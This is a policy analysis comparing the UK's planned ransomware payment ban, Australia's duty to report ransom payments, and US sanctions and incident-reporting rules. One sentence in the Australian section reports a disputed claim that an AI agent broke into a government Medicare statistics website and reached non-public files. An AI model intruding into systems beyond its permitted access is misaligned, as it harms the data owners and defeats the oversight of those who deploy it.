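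In a separate Home Office poll of the general public in 2024, 68% agreed that it is wrong for a business to pay a ransom because the money could fund more crime. People were less certain when the questions described particular kinds of business and their reasons for paying. The poll is a better guide to public opinion than the consultation, but it measures disapproval of paying, and people can disapprove without wanting a ban.

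The government interpreted the consultation responses as strongly supporting the ban and compulsory reporting, but divided on advance notice. It promised to keep developing all three. It also added proof of compliance to the advance notice regime, which a victim could show to any broker or other firm it asked to handle the payment.

### Sixteen months without a bill

In November 2025 the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) noted that the measures were missing from the government's main cybersecurity legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had just started its passage through Parliament. A group of MPs was promoting a private member's bill on ransomware reporting, but few such bills become law without the government's help.

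By February 2026, the targeted ban looked most likely to survive, according to the law firm Goodwin. Its paper *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) described the final shape of the regime as unsettled. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, doubted how advance notice would work in practice, because it could not tell which service would handle the notices and officials would have to respond quickly to help a victim decide.

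### What the government announced in December 2026

The ban changed little. The Cabinet Office announced that hospitals, councils and schools would be unable to pay ransoms, along with infrastructure providers "from power stations to transport hubs". The announcement reduced the reporting duty and did not mention advance notice.

| Measure | Consultation, January 2025 | Response, July 2025 | Announcement, December 2026 |
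|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ban | Public sector and regulated infrastructure | Development continues | Public sector and infrastructure |
| Suppliers | Open question | Under study | No mention |
| Advance notice | Victims outside the ban, with a possible threshold | Development continues | No mention |
| Reporting of attacks | All victims, or those above a threshold | Development continues, scope undecided | Medium and large organizations |

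In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Security Minister Dan Jarvis gave the reporting deadlines. Martin reports that organizations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. In its July 2025 response, the Home Office had counted the 72 hours from the attack itself. Counting from discovery is more realistic, because intruders can spend a long time in a network before anyone notices them.

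The ban also covers payments to attackers who steal data without locking anything, according to a BBC report relayed by Zorz (2026) in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. This matters because many gangs now rely on theft alone. If the ban applied only to encryption, a gang could keep collecting from hospitals by copying patient records.

The wording of the law could still leave a gap. In the consultation, the Home Office defined ransomware as a type of malicious software. A law that uses this definition might not cover intruders with stolen passwords, who may not need such software. A definition based on the demand for money would cover them.

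The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind. North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies to pay ransoms, so the UK ban is new in applying to a whole country and in including private companies that run infrastructure.

Businesses too small for the reporting duty can report voluntarily. More than 300 did so in the past year through Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The government has also set aside £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks.

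Voluntary reporting probably misses most attacks on small firms. Organizations must report serious breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office, which received 511 reports of ransomware in the second quarter of 2023. The figures come from different years and different groups of victims, but they suggest that a legal duty produces many more reports than encouragement does. If small businesses and individuals are exempt, the new duty cannot ensure that "all cases of ransomware are logged", as the Cabinet Office says it will.

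The reporting exemption does spare a sole trader from having to file two reports during a crisis. It is also less likely to redirect attacks than an exemption from a payment ban. A gang gains little by choosing a victim who is exempt from reporting, because victims who must report can still pay.

### How advance notice disappeared

Martin writes that under the December plan, victims outside the ban would report a payment only after making it, and officials would have no way to intervene beforehand. He found no mention of the earlier payment prevention regime in either the announcement or the ministerial statement.

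CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* differs slightly, describing legislation that would introduce "payment notification obligations". This could mean that advance notice has survived, but it could equally mean a duty to notify the government after paying, and Martin is explicit about the order.

The government has not explained why it dropped the idea, but the consultation suggests some likely reasons. Organizations opposed it, and several of the longer submissions doubted that officials had the staff to run it for the whole economy. The underlying difficulty was speed, because a company losing money every hour needs an answer within a day or so, and officials would have to work out in that time whether an anonymous gang was under sanctions. The state would share the blame for the victim's losses if officials were slow, or for funding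 a sanctioned group if they let through a payment that reached one.

Dropping advance notice leaves victims to identify the gang themselves. Paying a sanctioned group remains illegal, but nobody in government has to check the payment first, and enforcement has barely begun. Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Banks and response firms also lose the proof of compliance that the Home Office had promised their clients.

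Officials may still hear about some attacks in time to influence whether the victim pays. Suppose a company discovers an attack on Monday, reports it on Wednesday and negotiates for another week. The police could use that week to offer help with recovery or warn the company that the gang is under sanctions. But they could not make the company delay payment, and a company that wanted to avoid talking to them first could pay on Tuesday and report on Thursday, still within the 72-hour limit.

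### A list that attackers cannot read

The ban is meant to make attackers avoid essential services, but they may be unable to tell which companies it covers. The government will inform the infrastructure operators concerned but will not publish a definitive list "for security reasons", according to the BBC report quoted by Martin. Presumably it does not want to show hostile states which companies the country most needs. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond.

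The secrecy makes little difference for hospitals, councils, schools or nuclear power stations, since anyone can see what they are. It is harder to tell which companies are critical in sectors such as food, finance and communications, where a few are vital and many are not. A gang that has broken into a food distributor has no easy way to find out whether the government regards the company as critical.

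The distributor could tell the gang that the law forbids it to pay. But a company outside the ban would benefit from making the same claim, and the gang cannot check without a public list. An experienced extortionist would probably believe neither company. Secrecy may therefore help some companies outside the ban to bluff, but it also means that covered companies cannot prove they are telling the truth. Intruders who have copied a company's files might find the government's letter among them, but by then the ban has failed to prevent the break-in.

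Banks and response firms also have trouble telling whether a payment is illegal. A bank cannot look up whether the ban covers its customer, so it has to rely on what the customer tells it unless the government gives banks a private way to check. In 2025, the Home Office was still working out who would be liable for illegal payments.

The government could describe the covered companies without naming them, for example as every electricity distributor above a certain size. Gangs could then work out whom the ban covers, but so could hostile states. Or it could ban payments throughout the thirteen sectors, which are already publicly known. That would need no list of companies, but it would also bar payments by many companies whose failure would endanger nobody.

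Even a published list would deter only attackers who read it. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London, held a workshop for 38 people, mostly senior figures from infrastructure companies, response firms, insurers and law firms. According to Zorz, some participants thought a ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists who don't target the UK in particular.

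They also expected the gangs to cope with the loss of income, since British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world's total. If British victims pay about as much as others, gangs would keep more than nine-tenths of their revenue even if all British victims stopped paying. The targeted ban would cost them even less, because most British companies could still pay.

This objection is strongest against the aim of putting gangs out of business. The government also wants to make Britain "the hardest place in the world" for ransomware, which only requires gangs to prefer victims elsewhere. A gang that switches to victims in another country is a success for the government, but one that switches from a British hospital to a British manufacturer is at best a partial success. Opportunistic attackers may not change whom they target at all.

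### What is still undecided

The government plans to include the measures in its National Security Bill, which it announced in the King's Speech, the annual outline of its legislative programme. On 3 December Martin described the bill as still forthcoming. Parliament will have to pass it and could change the ban before doing so. Until then, no ransomware statute stops a council, hospital or power company from paying a ransom, although sanctions and terrorist financing laws still apply.

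More detail should come in the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government has delayed more than once. It had not appeared by the time of the announcement, and the Cabinet Office expected to publish it in the week beginning 7 December 2026.

The Cabinet Office gave no start date for either the ban or the reporting duty, and it did not define a medium-sized organization. When the Home Office asked in 2025 how to set a threshold for reporting, 63% of respondents favoured annual turnover, 53% sector and 40% the number of employees. A trading firm with few staff and a very large turnover could have to report under a threshold based on turnover but not under one based on staff numbers.

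Zorz cites a BBC report that organizations breaking the ban would face sanctions including fines, but the government has not set the amounts. A fine on a public hospital would come out of the same budget as patient care, so fines may be a better deterrent for private infrastructure companies.

The government also has not explained how far the ban reaches beyond Britain. Some respondents asked in 2025 what would happen if a company's foreign parent paid on its behalf, and the Home Office promised to clarify the scope. Many British infrastructure companies have overseas owners. If the law binds only the British subsidiary, its parent could pay the ransom from abroad, and that payment would be worth just as much to the attackers.

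## Australia's duty to report ransom payments

Australia considered a ban before Britain did, but decided to let victims pay as long as they told the government afterwards. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million have had 72 hours to report a ransom payment. The same duty applies to operators of critical infrastructure. The Record's *Australian ransomware victims now must tell the government if they pay up* describes Australia as the first country to impose such a duty.

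### From a ban to a reporting duty

Two breaches in late 2022 started Australia's debate over ransom payments. Attackers took customer records from Optus, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, demanded A$1.5 million and then withdrew the demand. Other attackers stole data from the health insurer Medibank. After it refused to pay, they published health claims data on about 480,000 people, including records of abortions and treatment for drug addiction. Clare O'Neil, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, then raised the idea of making ransom payments a crime.

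About a year later, the government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy dropped the ban in favour of reporting. The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy* reports that O'Neil still preferred a ban but said it was the wrong time "because we haven't done the hard work". She also said small businesses and citizens felt unable to cope with attacks alone. A ban would have taken away their last resort. She said the government would consider a ban again in two years. By early 2026 there was still no ban, and officials only advised businesses not to pay.

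Neither policy is well suited to the breaches that prompted it. Medibank refused to pay, as did the lender Latitude Financial and the law firm HWL Ebsworth in 2023. A ban would not have changed those decisions, although its supporters could say that it might have discouraged the attackers. Under a duty to report payments, none of the three would have had a payment to report.

### The options and their costs

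The strategy proposed that businesses report any ransomware attack. By the time the Cyber Security Bill reached Parliament in October 2024, the government had narrowed this to attacks in which the victim paid. The Department of Home Affairs explained why in *Mandatory Ransomware Payment Reporting* (2024), a cost-benefit analysis of four options, none of which was a ban.

| Option | Businesses counted in the costing | Reports expected each year | Cost to business over ten years |
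|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | No estimate | No new cost |
| Encourage voluntary reports | 56,783 | 806, including 202 of payments | A$17.8 million |
| Require reports of payments, turnover above A$10 million | 48,908 | 145 | A$13.9 million |
| Require reports of payments, turnover above A$3 million | 170,349 | 242 | A$47.8 million |
| Require reports of demands and payments, turnover above A$3 million | 170,349 | 968 | A$49.6 million |

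The department chose to require reports of payments, with a threshold of A$3 million. In about 60% of the submissions on the proposal, respondents wanted a threshold below A$10 million, partly because they feared that a high one would encourage gangs to attack smaller firms.

Almost all of the A$47.8 million is the cost of preparing to report. Someone at each business spends about three hours reading the guidance, writing a procedure and telling colleagues, though most of these businesses will never pay a ransom. Filing a report takes up to three more hours and costs about A$256.

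Requiring victims to report demands as well as payments would have quadrupled the number of reports for only A$1.9 million more over ten years, so cost was a weak reason to leave demands out. The department argued more convincingly that a demand arrives while the victim's staff are still trying to contain the attack, and that many victims already have to report the incident to other regulators. But without reports of demands, the government cannot work out what share of victims pay.

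The forecast of 242 payments is a rough guess. The department started from the 450 to 500 ransomware reports officials had been receiving each year and tripled them to allow for unreported attacks. It then assumed that a third of victims pay, which gave 484 payments, and that half of those came from businesses below the threshold. Surveys had put the share of Australian victims who pay at between 20% and 75%, which would give a forecast of about 145 to 540 payments.

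Ministers lacked reliable figures on ransom payments. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister who introduced the bill, said that Australian businesses had paid attackers an average of A$9.27 million in 2023, according to techpartner.news' *Extensive cyber security bill tabled at parliament*. His department's analysis cited a survey that put the average ransom at A$1.03 million. Burke argued that compulsory reports would show how much businesses were paying, to whom and how, and the gap between the two averages supports his case.

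A parliamentary committee recommended that Parliament pass the bill urgently. iTnews' *Cyber security bill recommended for 'urgent' parliamentary approval* reports that the committee wanted the reporting duty to cover an attack only to the extent that it related to a business's operations in Australia. Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act in November 2024.

### Who must report, and what

Part 3 of the Act covers any business that operates in Australia and had a turnover of at least A$3 million in the previous financial year. The threshold is proportionally lower for a business that traded for only part of that year. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active* gives the example of a company that opened 73 days before the year ended. Since 73 days is a fifth of a year, its threshold is A$600,000.

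Operators of specified critical infrastructure, whatever their size, must report ransom payments. The duty covers about 6.5% of registered businesses, which account for roughly half of all business turnover. The law firm Sparke Helmore notes that federal and state bodies are exempt, so the duty leaves out much of the public sector, which the British ban targets first. The federal government had already pledged not to pay ransoms for attacks on its own networks.

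Reportable payments include money, gifts, services and any other benefit given to the extortionist, even if someone else hands them over on the victim's behalf. The Department of Home Affairs' FAQ gives the example of an attack on a foreign software supplier. If the attack locks out an Australian customer, and the customer receives a demand and hires a foreign firm that negotiates and pays, the customer must report the payment. If the supplier pays US$5,000 to unlock its own files, and the customer is unaffected and knows nothing about it, the customer has nothing to report.

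The duty also applies when a parent company pays from abroad, once the Australian business learns that the payment was made on its behalf. Britain has not yet said how its ban would treat such payments. They are easier to cover with a reporting duty than with a ban, because a subsidiary can report a payment that it had no power to prevent.

The 72 hours run from the payment, or from the moment the business learns that someone else has paid for it. The report must give:

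- when the attack happened and how it affected the business and its customers
- the malware used and the security flaws exploited, if any
- what the attackers demanded, what they received and by what method
- a brief description of any communications and negotiations with them.

A business has to supply only what it knows or could find out by a reasonable search. If it refuses to pay, it has no duty to report under Part 3.

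Reports go through an online form run by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. ASD can use the reports to help victims, but the Department of Home Affairs enforces the duty. Until the end of 2025, the department focused on explaining the rules and aimed to act only on egregious breaches. It planned a more active approach from 1 January 2026.

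The penalty for failing to report is up to 60 penalty units, currently A$19,800 according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). The government raises the value of a unit from time to time. Companies may face more. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts their maximum at A$99,000, which fits a general rule in federal law that multiplies civil penalties by five for companies.

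Even the higher figure is small compared with a typical ransom. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Australia 2026* (2026) gives a median Australian payment of US$855,000, more than ten times the maximum fine. A company that paid to keep a breach secret has a strong reason not to report the payment, and will probably care more about the chance of being caught than the size of the fine.

### Limits on the use of reports

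Victims may hesitate to report a payment because they fear that regulators will act against them. Several submissions to the government, including one from the bank ANZ, raised this concern. The Act therefore restricts what officials can do with a report.

Courts cannot admit a ransom payment report as evidence against the business that filed it in most criminal or civil proceedings. The agencies that receive the report may use it to help the victim, respond to the attack, do intelligence work or brief ministers, but not to investigate the victim for other offences. The business keeps its legal privilege. It is also not liable for damages for anything it does in good faith to comply, according to *Australian Cyber Security Bill* by the law firm Hall & Wilcox.

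A report can still be used as evidence that the business lied in it, obstructed officials or broke the reporting rules. Royal commissions and coroners can also use it.

The restrictions apply to the report, and the payment gets no immunity. Suppose a company pays a gang, reports the payment, and then learns that the gang was under sanctions. Prosecutors could not rely on the report, but they could build the same case from bank records obtained through their ordinary powers. Gilbert + Tobin adds that the bill did not clarify when paying a ransom is legal. An honest report therefore adds little to a victim's legal risk, but it does not remove the risk from the payment.

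### Ninety-four reports

In the eight months to January 2026, covered businesses reported 75 payments, seven to 13 a month, and critical infrastructure operators reported another 19. The security company Secolve obtained most of the business figures through a freedom of information request, and iTnews got more recent ones from Home Affairs. No later total appears to be public, nor does any penalty imposed since the stricter phase began.

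Ninety-four reports in eight months is equivalent to 141 a year, or about one for every 1,200 covered businesses. This annual rate is 58% of the department's forecast, and lower than the 202 payment reports a year it expected from a voluntary scheme. Either businesses pay less often than the department assumed, or many are not reporting their payments. The department expects the number of reports to rise as businesses become familiar with the duty, which suggests it thinks some payments are going unreported.

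Surveys suggest that businesses make many more payments than they report. The department's analysis cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy McGrathNicol of 500 Australian businesses with more than 50 employees. Of these, 280 had suffered a ransomware attack in the past five years, and 75% of those had paid. If the businesses under the reporting duty paid at even a tenth of the surveyed businesses' rate, they would make about 1,400 payments a year, ten times the number reported.

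These surveys are a poor guide to how many payments the duty misses. The department cautions that most of them did not use random samples, and executives who have experienced an attack may be more willing to answer ransomware surveys. It is safest to treat the 94 reports as close to a minimum. The number of separate payments could be slightly lower, because if a shared supplier paid on behalf of several businesses, each might report the same payment. The reports show that larger Australian businesses pay ransoms every month against official advice.

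The count cannot show whether payments are rising or falling, because Australia had no comparable count before May 2025. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean that businesses are paying more ransoms or that the threat of a fine is persuading more of them to report. ASD's own figures have the same problem. It responded to 1,524 cybersecurity incidents of all kinds in the year to June 2026, up from 1,253 the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks better awareness and reporting probably explain the rise.

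Officials could estimate what share of businesses comply by checking the reports against independent evidence of who paid. The leaked chats of the Silent Ransom Group, for example, identified victims who had paid in secret. If a similar leak named 20 Australian payers above the threshold and five had filed reports, compliance would be about 25%.

The count also does not show what share of victims pay, since those who refuse do not have to report. The share cannot be worked out from ASD's 1,524 incidents either, because they include attacks without a ransom demand and attacks on government bodies that are exempt from the duty. The lack of data on victims who refuse is a serious weakness if the government returns to the idea of a ban, because it would need to know how they manage without paying to judge whether Australia is ready for one.

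Payment reports would also miss an intruder that demands no money. Martin reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government Medicare statistics website in June and reached non-public files. Security researchers have questioned his description of the incident. If an AI agent broke into a private company in the same way and demanded nothing, the company would have no payment to report.

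### What the public learns

*Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, welcomed the duty on the day it began but objected that the law did not require the government to publish what it learned. It called for combined, anonymised figures to appear in ASD's annual threat report or on a web page. Security companies and researchers could then see which industries attackers were targeting, and outsiders could judge whether the policy was working.

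The department had planned in its 2024 analysis to distribute anonymous findings from the reports every quarter, but the first payment totals reached the public through a freedom of information request and a journalist's questions.

A Home Affairs spokesperson told iTnews that the Act restricts the use of information about individual payment amounts. That is a good reason to withhold what a particular company paid, but it does not explain why the department could not publish a median, since it has already released monthly counts without identifying anyone.

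A median from real payments would be useful because surveys disagree about whether payments are rising or falling. CFOtech Australia's *Average ransomware payments in Australia halve to AUD $711,000* (2025) reports that the average fell from A$1.35 million to A$711,000 in a year. Sophos found that the median rose from US$186,000 to US$855,000 between its 2025 and 2026 reports. Both could be right, since the two surveys cover different businesses and periods. Home Affairs should have the amounts that businesses reported paying.

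ASD's experience suggests that information from victims can help reduce attacks, although Jeff Wichman, a former ransom negotiator who now works for the security company Semperis, told The Record that the payment reports would only help the government build a profile of the attackers. In August 2025, Martin reports, evidence from several attacks by the Akira ransomware group pointed to a known flaw in SonicWall products. ASD found around 40 Australian organizations that might be vulnerable and published an alert, and it said the attacks then declined. The useful evidence was how the attackers got in. Victims can supply that information whether or not they pay, but Part 3 requires it only from those who do.

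## Why the United States has not banned ransom payments

A company in the United States can usually pay a ransom lawfully. Federal officials advise against it, and sanctions law forbids payments to certain people, groups and places, but Congress has never passed a general ban on ransom payments. In March 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments, but more than four years later that requirement has not taken effect.

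### Liability for paying the wrong gang

The federal government used to sound more sympathetic to victims who paid. In October 2019 the FBI said it did not advocate paying but understood that executives who could not keep a business running would "evaluate all options", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A year later the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, published its *Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2020). OFAC warned that banks, insurers and response firms that help victims pay could be breaking sanctions law.

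Americans may not deal with anyone on OFAC's sanctions list, or with embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, even through a go-between. The list includes the Russian group Evil Corp, North Korea's Lazarus Group and the developer of the Cryptolocker ransomware. It does not cover every gang, and OFAC sometimes adds names years after the attacks begin. Cryptolocker started infecting computers in 2013, but OFAC did not list its developer until December 2016. A victim that wants to pay a listed gang can apply for a licence, which OFAC refuses by default.

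OFAC holds that it can fine a payer who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the recipient was under sanctions, a standard known as strict liability. A Treasury spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2020) that companies could be liable even if they did not know whom they were paying.

A victim could therefore hire investigators, find no link to a listed group, pay, and still be liable if a link emerged later. This could easily happen, according to the *Commentary on U.S. Sanctions-Related Risks for Ransomware Payments* (2024), written by a working group of The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research institute. Gangs license malware from other criminals and work hard to hide who they are, so investigators may not identify them until months or years after the payment deadline.

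The working group also thinks OFAC overstates its powers. OFAC relies on two statutes. Parts of the older one, the Trading with the Enemy Act, apply only to a person with "knowledge or reasonable cause to believe" that the other party is an enemy. Some rules under the newer International Emergency Economic Powers Act may impose strict liability, but other parts of that law require knowledge or intent. Dolan goes further in a law review comment, *Fighting Ransomware in the Dark*, and argues that OFAC's policy is entirely unlawful. By October 2024 no court had published a decision on sanctions and ransomware, so a victim relying on these arguments would have been the first to test them.

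### Credit for reporting

In September 2021, OFAC replaced its advisory with the *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments*. The new version added that the government "strongly discourages" all private companies and citizens from paying, and it gave victims more incentive to cooperate.

Under OFAC's 2020 advisory, a prompt and complete report to law enforcement counted as a significant reason to reduce a penalty. Under the 2021 version, such a report also counts as voluntary disclosure of the violation, and reports to other federal agencies are accepted too. Precautions such as offline backups and staff training also count in the victim's favor. If a victim has taken these precautions, reported quickly and kept cooperating, OFAC is more likely to close the case with a private letter than with a public penalty.

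Whether this makes reporting worthwhile depends on how likely OFAC is to discover the payment anyway. Suppose it would discover one in ten unreported payments to listed gangs. Reporting makes discovery almost certain, so it lowers a victim's expected penalty only if OFAC cuts the penalty by more than 90% in return. A private letter with no fine would be a large enough cut, but OFAC says only that this outcome is "more likely".

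Dolan believes the threat of penalties discourages reporting. He cites a 2022 Senate staff report, which found that victims tell the government about only around a quarter of ransomware attacks. That figure fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because victims also stay quiet to avoid lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment.

### No public case against a payer

OFAC does not seem to have publicly carried out its threat. IT Brew (2022) reported in December 2022 that OFAC had taken no public action against a US company for paying a ransom to a sanctioned party. The Sedona Conference found no such action against a victim or a third party as of October 2024. It is less clear whether OFAC took any in 2025 or 2026.

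OFAC does bring other cases. In 2025 it settled 11 matters and issued three penalty notices, worth more than $265 million in total, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). Over $215 million came from a single case against a venture capital firm. The remaining $50 million or so is close to the previous year's total of $49 million.

OFAC may have handled ransomware cases that nobody outside it knows about, since it can close cases with private letters. It may also be unable to show who received the money, or unwilling to fine a company that criminals have just attacked. But being extorted is not a reliable defence. In 2007 the banana company Chiquita pleaded guilty to paying a Colombian paramilitary group that the US had designated as terrorist, and agreed to a $25 million fine. The Sedona Conference cites this as enforcement against a company that paid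 extortionists.

Sanctions penalties pose a modest financial threat to a single victim. In 2021 the maximum civil penalty was $311,562 or twice the payment, whichever was greater. Suppose a victim pays $400,000, there is a 10% chance that the gang is under sanctions, and OFAC would discover a quarter of such violations. Even if OFAC always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $20,000, or 5% of the ransom. A company losing $20,000 an hour because of the attack would probably still pay the ransom.

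A response firm faces the same risk repeatedly. If it handled 100 such payments, it would expect to send ten to listed gangs, and OFAC would discover two or three. The firm also earns only a fee on each payment, while the maximum penalty depends on the whole ransom. IT Brew quotes the view that OFAC aimed its warnings less at victims than at the insurers, lawyers, negotiators and payment companies who assist them. These businesses can refuse to handle a payment that looks risky, so the rule may stop some payments without any public penalties, though nobody has published a count.

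The Treasury has acted more openly against the people who receive and launder ransoms. In September 2021 OFAC sanctioned SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled proceeds from at least eight kinds of ransomware. In 2026 the Treasury announced, in coordination with Britain, more sanctions on people who enable ransomware attacks.

### Why advisers stopped short of a ban

The fullest American case against an immediate ban comes from the Ransomware Task Force, a group of specialists from government, industry and nonprofits that issued its main report in 2021. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that later published Brammer's study, convened the group. The task force's members agreed that governments should discourage payments but disagreed on whether to prohibit them, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*.

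One of their reasons, Krebs on Security (2021) reported, was that attacks are cheap and carry little risk, so a ban would not necessarily make criminals give up ransomware. Galinkin's estimates of what attacks cost and earn support this view.

Philip Reiner of the institute also doubted that the Treasury had enough staff to clear ransom payments in time to help a victim. British respondents raised the same doubt about advance notice of payments, which Britain has since dropped.

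Three years later, the task force's co-chairs set out their position in more detail in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024). They accept that a ban could eventually reduce crime because attackers want money. But they argue that it would do more harm than good under present conditions, since most organizations are still unprepared to resist an attack or recover from one. Hospitals, schools and local governments are heavily attacked and short of money.

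They also see no good way to handle exceptions. A ban without exceptions would push desperate victims to pay in secret. If a government publicly exempted some organizations, attackers would prefer to target them, and other organizations would press for exemptions after each serious disruption. A waiver system would avoid naming anyone in advance, but few victims would use it, because most want to pay quickly and quietly. Gangs could also test the government's resolve by attacking essential services.

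The worry that a ban would lead victims to pay in secret applies only to payments they would otherwise disclose. If the Senate figure is still right, victims already don't report about three-quarters of attacks to the government. But much of what the police know comes from the remaining quarter, and they could lose some of that information just when they need it to enforce the ban.

Preparation matters more to the dispute. The payment rate Coveware reports has kept falling since the co-chairs wrote, so fewer victims now seem to need the option of paying. But public bodies, which governments usually want a ban to cover first, may not have improved, since most of those in Sophos's 2026 survey still paid.

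Daniel and colleagues do not reject a ban for good. They propose 16 milestones to reach beforehand, including:

- minimum security standards for critical infrastructure and local governments
- a public fund to help victims recover without paying
- an end to tax deductions for ransom payments
- compulsory reporting of ransomware attacks.

Each milestone was supposed to take at most 24 months, although the co-chairs expected the whole process to take several years. They allowed six to 12 months for compulsory reporting, so the US would have had it by April 2025 if it had started at once.

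The co-chairs also note that a government could ban payments in stages, starting with public bodies, and that the US might be able to do so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which OFAC already uses. They would prefer a new statute because it would last longer and send attackers a clearer signal. If they are right about the existing law, a president could try to impose a ban without new legislation.

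According to Cybersecurity Dive, the co-chairs concede that a ban may be easier for a government than years of work on preparedness, but they think it would almost certainly have the wrong effect. Several of them worked for security companies or an insurance underwriter, which could gain from some of the milestones. The memo gives their personal views, and its main arguments don't depend on who makes them.

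The federal government has been stricter with itself. In 2022 Michael Stawasz, a senior computer crime official at the Justice Department, said the government had declared that it would not pay ransoms, which he hoped would make it less of a target. He acknowledged that he did not have to run a local government whose police files might be locked. In 2023 dozens of countries in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a coalition led by the US, agreed that their national government institutions should not pay either. The pledge does not bind private companies or American states and cities.

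### A reporting law without a rule

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Covered organizations will have to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

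The law could give American officials data that Australia lacks on victims who refuse to pay. CISA would also receive reports from victims of serious attacks who did not pay, so it could calculate what share of covered victims pay and compare how well those who paid and those who did not recover.

Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report and which incidents count. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, then missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. It collected more comments at a series of town halls in June 2026 and aimed to finish by September. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

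The rule's final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still under review on 10 November. There was no news of its publication by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else can report voluntarily.

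Australia took less than eight months to turn a bill into a working reporting duty. Its task was simpler because it dropped the idea of mandatory reports for every attack and required them only for payments. CIRCIA requires reports of both incidents and payments, and most of the objections concern the incident reports.

CISA estimated in its proposal that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. They include any organization in 16 critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. At the town halls, many participants asked CISA to narrow this definition, and many wanted to drop the size test (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

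Participants also said the proposal would flood CISA with reports of little value. An organization would have to report any sufficiently serious incident, even on systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. A large power company might have to report an attack that shut down its payroll system but left its power stations running.

Other companies objected to reporting the same attack twice. Hospitals already have reporting duties under health privacy law, and listed companies have to disclose serious incidents to investors. CIRCIA exempts an organization that has sent another federal agency a substantially similar report on a similar timetable, if that agency has an agreement to share the report with CISA. But in the 2024 proposal, CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

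Some participants saw a security risk in the reports themselves, because a collection of details about companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. CISA was open to suggestions for reducing what companies must report.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot yet check how well the rule fits because its text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note from the law firm Wiley, advised those with remaining concerns to request meetings with White House officials during the review.

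CIRCIA is more lenient toward victims than OFAC. Dolan says federal, state and local governments may not bring enforcement actions based on what a victim discloses in a report. As in Australia, this protection covers the information in the report more clearly than the payment itself.

### North Carolina and Florida

In November 2021, North Carolina became the first state to ban ransom payments by public bodies, and Florida's ban took effect in July 2022. The two bans differ in several ways, according to StateScoop, McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*, and The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*.

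| | North Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not pay | State agencies, cities, counties, schools, community colleges and the state university | State agencies, counties and municipalities, but not schools |
| Talking to attackers | Forbidden | Allowed, but the victim may not comply with a demand |
| Telling the state | Victims must consult the state's IT department | Victims must report within 12 hours of discovery |
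| Afterwards | No equivalent duty noted | Local governments must explain what happened within a week of recovery |

North Carolina's ban on talking to attackers makes its refusal to pay more believable, because attackers cannot draw officials into bargaining. But the ban also prevents public bodies from negotiating to gain time or find out what the attackers took, which victims can do even if they don't intend to pay. The state instead sends a task force, which includes the National Guard, to help public bodies recover. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, told The Record that the ban has no exceptions.

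Florida's law shows how the wording problem in the British plans could arise in practice. It defines a ransomware incident as one in which someone "introduces software" and then demands a ransom. The definition covers threats to publish stolen data, but it might not cover an intruder who logged in with a stolen password and copied files without installing anything.

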